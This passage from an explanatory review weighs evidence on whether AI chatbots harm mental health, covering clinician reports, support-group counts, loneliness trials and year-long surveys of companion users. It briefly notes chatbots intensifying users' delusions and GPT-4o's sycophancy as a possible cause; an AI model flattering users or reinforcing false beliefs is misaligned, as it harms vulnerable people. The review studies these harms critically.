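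Clinicians' recollections have different problems. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to *The New York Times*, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises some of their accounts. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated in a year. All the people she evaluated faced charges for violent felonies, so the rate of about 7% can't be applied to other patients. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year, but not the total number seen. Bergson and colleagues studied the same hospital's records, so some of the seven may be among their 28.

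### Support groups and the effect of publicity

The largest known collection of personal accounts belongs to the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson, a Canadian entrepreneur, founded in March 2025 after a chatbot-related crisis in his family. Its numbers have grown quickly:

- In 2025, Futurism reported more than 50 submissions to its online form and over two dozen active members in its support chat.
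- In January 2026, WCBU (2026), a public radio station in Illinois, put the membership at around 200.
- Later in 2026, The Hustle put it at about 400.

Some of the 400 members are relatives and friends, so fewer than 400 have had a crisis themselves. The project has also gathered stories from people who may not have joined. By March 2026 these stories came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a *Guardian* article quoted by Stephen.

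Severe cases are probably overrepresented in the accounts Brisson collected. The Logic reports that when he first asked for accounts, he received ten in a week, six of which involved claims of hospitalisation or death. People whose relative has died have much more reason to reply to such an appeal than people who believed a strange theory for a weekend and then laughed about it.

Fifteen suicides are too few to show whether chatbots affect the suicide rate. Roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have used it shortly beforehand. The project's 15 cases could all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of the deaths to which chatbots contributed. Investigators can only tell by examining each case.

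Publicity also changes how many people come forward. A man whom WCBU calls James contacted the group after reading a *New York Times* article that mentioned it. Another man, Jim, had recovered from a crisis involving xAI's chatbot Grok when he saw a news story about Brisson, according to the Pulitzer Center. In such cases the crises had already happened, so publicity reduces the undercount.

Increased reporting can create a false trend. If 1,000 people a year had a chatbot-related mental health crisis and the share who reported it rose from 1% to 10%, reports would grow from 10 to 100 with no increase in crises. Mentions of possible harm in the Danish records rose over time, and Østergaard attributes part of that rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. In Tennessee, 24 of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o's sycophancy could be one reason, but by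 then more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

Publicity can cause overcounting too. A family looking for an explanation may blame a chatbot for an illness that began earlier, and a doctor who has just read about AI psychosis may do the same. One person can also appear in several sources. Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT convinced him he had made a mathematical breakthrough, helped found the support group, has featured in news reports and is suing OpenAI. Adding up support group members, press reports and lawsuits would count him three times.

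Clinics could reduce several of these problems by asking every new psychiatric patient the same questions about chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking about it more routinely, as do Shah and Morrin. The number of recorded cases would then depend less on news coverage and on which patients volunteer the information, and clinics would also learn how many patients use chatbots without trouble.

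## Testing companion-style use in randomised trials

Counts of reported cases lack a comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Researchers can create one by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot. If they toss a coin for each of 1,000 people, the two groups will start out about equally lonely and about equally likely to have lost a partner or to lack support at home, even if nobody measures these things. If one group is clearly lonelier a month later, the researchers' instructions are the likely cause, as long as similar people stayed in both groups to the end.

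Trials of companion-style use mostly measure loneliness, which, unlike psychosis or suicide, is common enough for a few hundred people to show a change.

### Choices that random assignment leaves open

A trial's result depends on what the comparison group does. Suppose half an hour with a companion chatbot lowers a woman's loneliness score by two points, half an hour of watching videos doesn't change it, and half an hour on the phone to her sister lowers it by six. The chatbot is two points better than the videos but four points worse than the phone call. Researchers can also ask the comparison group to carry on as usual, which shows what happens when people fit a chatbot into their ordinary lives.

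Researchers also have to decide how long people use the chatbot and when to survey them. A survey straight after a 15-minute chat can detect relief, but not whether someone starts turning down invitations over the following month.

Many trials set a minimum amount of use and let people continue for longer. This is realistic, but people choose how much extra time to spend, so comparing light users with heavy users reintroduces confounding. People in the comparison group may also use chatbots on their own, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of any effect.

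One outcome can improve while another worsens. A man might feel less lonely because of a chatbot but see his friends less. Researchers who measure many outcomes need to name the main ones in advance, because about one test in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no real effect.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format with a type of conversation. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. The conversation was personal (for example, about what the person felt grateful for), non-personal or on any topic the person liked.

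The table gives the main regression results. Negative figures mean less of the outcome.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with any topic | Longer daily use (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | No clear difference | +0.03 (could be chance) | No clear difference | −0.05 |
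| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between randomised groups are small. Loneliness scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a gap of 0.04 points would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The largest gap, for dependence, would be about 0.15 standard deviations.

These comparisons are also slightly harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long each person used ChatGPT, which the assigned format affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. If a voice keeps people talking and longer conversations do harm, the adjustment would hide some of the voice's harm.

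The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. The researchers call text and open-ended conversation their controls, but people in those groups also used ChatGPT every day. Across the whole trial, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent and saw less of other people, is only a correlation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a required minimum, and their average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events in their lives. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, all because of the break-up. Testing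 heavy use properly would mean assigning people at random to either five minutes or an hour a day.

The trial could also have missed an early rise in dependence, because the researchers first measured it after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to show they had done so. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer, but without a companion.

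Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships and belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users had a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean Replika encouraged them to seek people out or left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

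Guingrich and Graziano argue that looking only at the overall result misses an important pattern. People who wanted more connection at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (correlation 0.40), and those who saw it as more human-like tended to report a larger effect on their social lives (correlation 0.52). The researchers call this a possible cause for concern, although the people who saw Replika as more human-like mostly described the effect as helpful.

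This pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because nobody randomly assigned participants to see Replika as human-like. Someone who enjoys the chats may credit Replika with feelings and also say it has helped. Seeing Replika as human-like was also not significantly linked to scores on the social health questionnaire. Researchers could test the idea by giving people the same chatbot with and without a name, a backstory and claims to have feelings.

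Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of survey respondents from the Replika group had continued chatting, while 62% of the games group had continued playing. Most of these people had not sought out a companion, so the Replika figure is weak evidence about users who had.

### The smallest effect a trial can detect

A result of "no significant difference" is only informative if the trial was large enough to detect a difference that matters. For two groups of equal size, a useful approximation is:

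smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

In this formula, n is the number of people in each group, and the result is in standard deviations. The term √(2 ÷ n) is the standard error, the typical amount by which two group averages differ through chance alone. A difference usually counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, making it 2.8 standard errors in total, the chance of a significant result would rise to 80%.

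Guingrich and Graziano analysed 78 Replika users and 77 game players. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects above about 0.45 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2 ÷ 77.5)), roughly the size of the Woebot therapy chatbot's effect on students' depression. If Replika changed loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, such a trial would detect a significant difference only about one time in four. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

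Researchers can detect smaller effects than the formula gives by adjusting for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, this cuts the smallest detectable effect by 40%.

### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, with another person online, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the chatbot and 7.1 after the human conversation. It fell by 3.1 points after YouTube, a drop that could be due to chance, and rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing.

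The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 37 in the YouTube group. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results were similar when they included those people.

A larger experiment compared three GPT-4 chatbots. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who used a plain assistant. It hardly changed among those whose chatbot could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. People also felt far more "heard" by the companion. All 1,381 participants typed messages to a chatbot, so typing alone can't explain the difference. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they answered the same loneliness questions before and after a chat with an obviously friendly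 companion.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which one group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and another only reported how lonely they felt. Over the week, chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, and their scores after a session were lower than the comparison group's.

However, chatbot users' scores before a session were not obviously lower than the comparison group's, which were 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. This suggests that most of the relief had gone by the next day. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, similarly describes the benefit as acute and says it doesn't accumulate from one session to the next. Brief relief can still be valuable to someone having a bad night.

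The week-long trial also shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The comparison group's loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, although its members only answered questions. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. Without a similar group who didn't use it, nobody can tell how much of that decline the chatbot caused.

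### A supportive chatbot compared with a stranger

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether daily relief accumulates over time. She and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

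Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely than the journal group by the end of the trial. With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the chatbot might still have been slightly better or worse than the journal.

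Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that people also need to give support, which students did less with Sam. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details. The pairs had also met briefly in person before texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam.

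Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they had many potential friends on campus. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly. The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's efforts to form a bond affect its users. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed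 a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points. The relationship-seeking versions left people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

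Users' emotional and social health did not differ detectably between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health, which combined loneliness and social contact. These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over four weeks.

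Discussing emotional matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this was more a missed benefit than a direct harm. Compared with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, emotional health was better after a month of political conversations and about the same after a month of emotional ones. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

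The researchers also found that 23% of participants became sadder about ending conversations while coming to like the chatbot less, and they called this pattern a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one produces one additional person with this pattern. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers over a month, and many of these people may have had no difficulty stopping.

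### Adding personal conversations or taking AI away

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. People asked to have the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, as Osmonbekov reports, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

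This trial is the strongest evidence that companion-style use can make people lonelier. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, its January 2026 registration, named loneliness, wellbeing and real-life contact as outcomes, so the researchers didn't pick them after seeing the results. However, with 12,365 participants, the trial could detect effects as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect can be too small for most people to notice.

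It is also unclear how much of the effect came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. Writing about personal problems in a diary every day could have a similar effect. In the UK trial of personal advice, wellbeing was slightly lower immediately after people had discussed a problem for 20 minutes. A third group who kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of writing about problems.

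In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 more. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. The formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.22 standard deviations for groups of this size, but surveying each person several times made the trial more sensitive.

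About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so companionship is unlikely to explain the result. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Asking a neighbour how to fix a tap, for example, may lead to a longer visit. Chatbot use can therefore displace social contact even when the user has no emotional bond with the chatbot. However, participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made a special effort to see people.

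The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, but that result is less certain because many people didn't answer the later survey, and they may have fared differently. About 76% of the 14-day group answered it, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

### Why the trials disagree

The table compares the trials' designs and loneliness results. The last column applies the formula to each group's approximate size, excluding any gain from adjusting for starting scores.

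| Trial | Comparison | When researchers measured loneliness | Result for chatbot or AI users | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one-week trial | Reporting loneliness only | Straight after each chat | Less lonely | 0.22 |
| Li | Journal or human peer | After two weeks | Same as journal, lonelier than peer group | 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Weekly for three weeks | No clear difference | 0.45 |
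| Kirk and colleagues | A colder chatbot | After four weeks | No clear difference | 0.15 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | After four weeks | Lonelier | 0.05 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up AI for two weeks | During the two weeks | Lonelier | 0.22 |

Much of the disagreement comes from when participants were asked about their loneliness. A conversation can ease loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later, so De Freitas's results and Li's can both be right. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as the companion in the one-week trial did. A chatbot that forgets everything each day may be a poorer companion.

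The trials' sizes probably explain some of the remaining differences in their results. If the effect in the French trial is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, the trials of Replika and Sam were most likely too small to detect it. Results from the larger trials are somewhat consistent on personal conversations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did. In the UK trial, they left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did. Both differences were so small that they may not matter to any individual.

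Longer use doesn't always bring worse results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellness chatbot at several universities. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the chatbot, whose positive emotions were also 0.33 standard deviations higher at the end. The comparison group received no alternative, so expectations may account for part of the benefit. The chatbot's purpose could also matter, since its developers designed it to improve wellbeing, and students who used it came to feel closer to their university.

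Few of these participants resembled the users who are thought to be most at risk. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and the average participant talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. A lonely man who chooses a companion chatbot and talks to it for four hours a night might benefit more than they did, or be harmed much more. Surveys that follow companion users for a year include more people like him, but they don't assign chatbot use at random.

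## Following companion users for a year

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can follow them for much longer than the few weeks most trials lasted. But because they don't decide who uses a chatbot, they have to infer its effects from whether chatbot use or wellbeing changes first.

### What repeated surveys add

A single survey can show that lonely people use chatbots more. With a second survey, researchers can ask whether people who used chatbots more in January had become lonelier by May than other people who were equally lonely in January. Cross-lagged analysis does this in both directions. In its simplest form, researchers fit two equations to everyone's answers:

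loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January

If b is above zero, heavier users became lonelier than their starting loneliness would predict. If d is above zero, lonelier people increased their use more than their starting use would predict.

This accounts for people who were lonely all along, but not for events that affect loneliness and chatbot use at different speeds. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves abroad in December. By January she is using a chatbot heavily but is only a little lonely, and by May she is very lonely. Enough people like her would push b above zero even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them.

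### Loneliness and chatbot use in four countries

Folk and Dunn, psychologists who worked together at the University of British Columbia, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), half of the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. In total, 979 participants completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three.

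In each survey, people reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey. "Social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship, so many of these people were probably not companion users in the usual sense.

People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and heavier use also tended to be followed by more isolation over the same interval. Folk told 404 Media that the effect of changes in use on later isolation was "small" and that the reverse effect was similar in size.

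He also cautioned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be driving both changes. Any spiral would also be weak if the links were small. If each link were 0.1 (an invented figure), a rise of one standard deviation in use would raise isolation by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, which would raise use by only 0.01 standard deviations four months after that. On average, participants' social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year.

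Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness when they measured loneliness with the single question on emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by describing social connection as a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, which she would not expect chatbot use to change. That is plausible, but a result that appears on one measure but not another could also be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

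They also asked about major events, such as moving house, becoming a parent or breaking up with a partner. People who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups are unlikely to explain the links. Smaller changes, such as a falling-out with a friend, could still explain them.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were much closer to being companion users. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

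The researchers measured engagement by how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. The intensity score included both time spent and questions such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

Users' habits lasted over the year. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the start scored 0.43 higher a year later, after adjustment for other factors. They also tended to use chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and confide in them more (0.28), and had nearly twice the odds of still using chatbots.

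There is less evidence that companionship leads to heavier use. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots used them more intensively a year later. But when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with the characters, the link was close to zero (0.03).

Wellbeing was the average of answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things is explained by a third. They tested whether continued use helped explain any link between earlier use and later wellbeing, and whether spending less time with other people in person helped explain any link between later use and wellbeing. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with companionship measured from people's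 own descriptions.

| Link | Intensity | Companionship | Confiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier use to later wellbeing, directly | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Earlier use to later wellbeing, through continued use | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Later use to in-person contact | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Later use to wellbeing, through in-person contact | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Later use to wellbeing, apart from in-person contact | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

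None of the direct links in the first row was statistically significant, and neither were the links in the last row. The others were.

To get the size of a path, researchers multiply its steps. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity in the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of extra time with others went with wellbeing about 0.15 higher. The path is therefore:

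−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.025 standard deviations

This is a tiny difference. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the six questions imply that one standard deviation of wellbeing is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.025 standard deviations is less than a twentieth of a point. It would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 49th.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links between chatbot engagement and lower wellbeing, but their estimates don't support "mainly". For intensity of engagement, the path through contact accounts for about 0.025 of a total of 0.085, or 30%. The remaining 0.06 is larger, and although it is not significantly different from zero, that doesn't show that the link is absent.

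### The people who did not return

Of the original 1,182 participants, 63% did not answer the second survey. Few of them seem to have refused. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 60% of the original group were no longer active there.

The odds of returning for the second survey were 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start, and 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of wellbeing. The second survey therefore under-represents the heaviest users, about whom there is most concern. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this drop doesn't show that users became less satisfied, because unhappier people were more likely to return.

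Dropout could also create a false link between use and wellbeing. Suppose that 400 light users and 400 heavy users are equally happy a year later: 200 in each group are happy and 200 are not. Half of the happy light users, the unhappy light users and the unhappy heavy users return, but only 50 of the 200 happy heavy users do, perhaps because the rest are busy. Among those who return, 50% of light users are happy but only 33% of heavy users are (50 out of 150). The chatbot would look harmful even though it made no difference. Zhang and colleagues tested whether intensity and wellbeing each predicted dropout, but not whether the two in combination did.

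They tried to correct for dropout with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first used everyone's answers to the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning. From this chance they calculated a number for each person who did return:

λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of returning, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The number is larger for people who were less likely to return. It is about 0.35 for a person with an 80% chance and 1.75 for a person with a 10% chance.

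The researchers then added λ to their equations as another variable. Someone who returns against the odds probably has a reason the survey didn't measure, such as a lot of free time. If such reasons also affect wellbeing, wellbeing should vary with λ, and the equations can separate that variation from the link between wellbeing and chatbot use.

The method is more reliable when some factor affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here, that factor seems to be the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But people who do many paid tasks online may also spend more time at home alone, in which case the correction could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias.

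### Whether chatbots displaced other people

To show social displacement, researchers need evidence that contact with people fell after chatbot use rose. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not distinguish someone who saw few people at both the start and end of the year from someone who had dropped their friends for a chatbot.

The order of events is also unknown, because later use, in-person contact and wellbeing were all measured in that same survey. A man who lost his job a month before the survey might feel worse, miss his colleagues and fill the time with Character.AI. The analysis would find the same path if the chatbot had instead kept him away from people. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that, in general, mediation analysis of answers collected at one time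 can't establish which came first.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. Each simulated score was a weighted mix of a person's earlier and later use, sometimes with random error added. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as earlier use got more weight. Recent use may matter more than use a year earlier. The same pattern would appear if unhappiness led people to use chatbots, so the test doesn't show which causes the other.

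The trial in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI provides better evidence on the order in which changes happened. Zhao and colleagues measured socialising after one week without AI and loneliness after two. In an exploratory analysis, extra time with people accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations (95% interval 0.001 to 0.057), and greater satisfaction with social life accounted for a fall of 0.054 (0.010 to 0.104).

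The researchers randomly assigned the break from AI but not the socialising, so something else could have increased socialising and reduced loneliness. Participants also used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so it is still unclear whether companion use displaces more or less contact.

### Replika users before and after

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 active Replika users. The researchers compared each person's language in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the chatbot, and compared the changes with those of similar Reddit users.

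After mentioning Replika, users wrote more about their relationships. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The comparison group is an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' study, in which everyone had used Character.AI. But people don't start using Replika, or writing about it, at random moments. A man might download it in the week his marriage ends, and matching based on his earlier posts wouldn't account for that. Someone who has found a place to talk about feelings may also become more open about them, without feeling any worse.

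### Users who may gain and users who may lose

An average effect near zero can mean that a chatbot has little effect on anyone, or that it helps some people and harms others. Suppose that of 100 users, 30 become less lonely by 0.4 standard deviations, 20 become lonelier by 0.6, and 50 don't change. The average change is zero, although half the users are affected.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and the UK who used AI for social purposes, mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used a statistical method to sort people into five groups according to how useful and enriching they found the AI, how close to it and in tune with it they felt, and how capable of having feelings they thought it was.

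| Group | Share of users | Closeness and care felt through the AI (1 to 7) | Loneliness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, the opposite of what a simple displacement theory would predict. But the survey was done only once, so it can't show whether anyone became better or worse off. The chatbot may have eased these users' loneliness, or people who bond easily with a chatbot may also bond easily with friends. This most attached group contained only about 30 people, and most differences in loneliness between groups could be due to chance. Group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness.

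Researchers don't yet agree on which users are most at risk. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an earlier study of Character.AI users found lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who turned to chatbots for emotional support. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that among older adults in Guangzhou, China, companion users were less lonely than others, and the difference was larger for people with fewer human connections.

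The two samples differ in age and culture, and an isolated pensioner may have fewer people for a chatbot to displace. The Guangzhou study also found that companion users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. In a survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, problematic use was likewise one of the factors that predicted loneliness, though the amount of use did not directly predict it. But in both studies, loneliness could have caused the dependence.

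In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. When people who had taken the break described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% mixed or worse results. These are people's own impressions, and some of their social lives would have changed without the break.

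*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's support may comfort lonely students while making real conversation feel more uncomfortable, which could leave them lonelier later. If these effects cancelled out, a study that measured only loneliness would find no overall effect.

### Adolescents

No published study appears to have followed adolescent companion users for a year. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' study was at least 18, and Folk and Dunn's participants were adults with an average age of 40. Teenagers in the large surveys answered questions only once. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls long-term research on young users a high priority, especially for those already at high risk.

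The results for adults may not apply to teenagers. Most teenagers see their classmates every school day whether or not they use a chatbot, which could limit how much it replaces time with other people. But they are still learning how to handle friendship and conflict.

Ha and colleagues are concerned about this second point, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). They use the term "relational displacement" for adolescents talking to AI in place of other people. They argue that teenagers who avoid difficult discussions with friends, relatives or partners may miss the chance to develop skills that protect against depression and loneliness. Testing this argument would require measuring those skills over several years.

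Preparing with a chatbot can also make people more likely to have a difficult conversation. In an experiment that Dunn describes to the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a hard conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with AI and half talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A teenager who rehearses an apology with a chatbot may therefore be more likely to make it.

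Any future study will have to account for which teenagers choose companions. Chatbots that act like a friend appeal most to adolescents who are already socially and emotionally vulnerable, according to *I am here for you* (2025). Researchers who compared users with non-users at the end of a year would therefore probably find the users worse off, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

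## Judging whether a safeguard works

A safeguard is anything a company or lawmaker adds to make a chatbot less harmful, from a change in training to a message suggesting a break. Researchers have often tested whether a safeguard changes a chatbot's replies, but rarely whether it leaves users better off.

### Four questions for any safeguard

A chatbot usually harms someone through a series of steps, such as giving a false answer that the user believes and acts on. Four questions help to judge a safeguard:

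1. Which step is it meant to prevent?
2. Does it change what the chatbot does?
3. Does it change what users believe or do?
4. Does it make anyone worse off?

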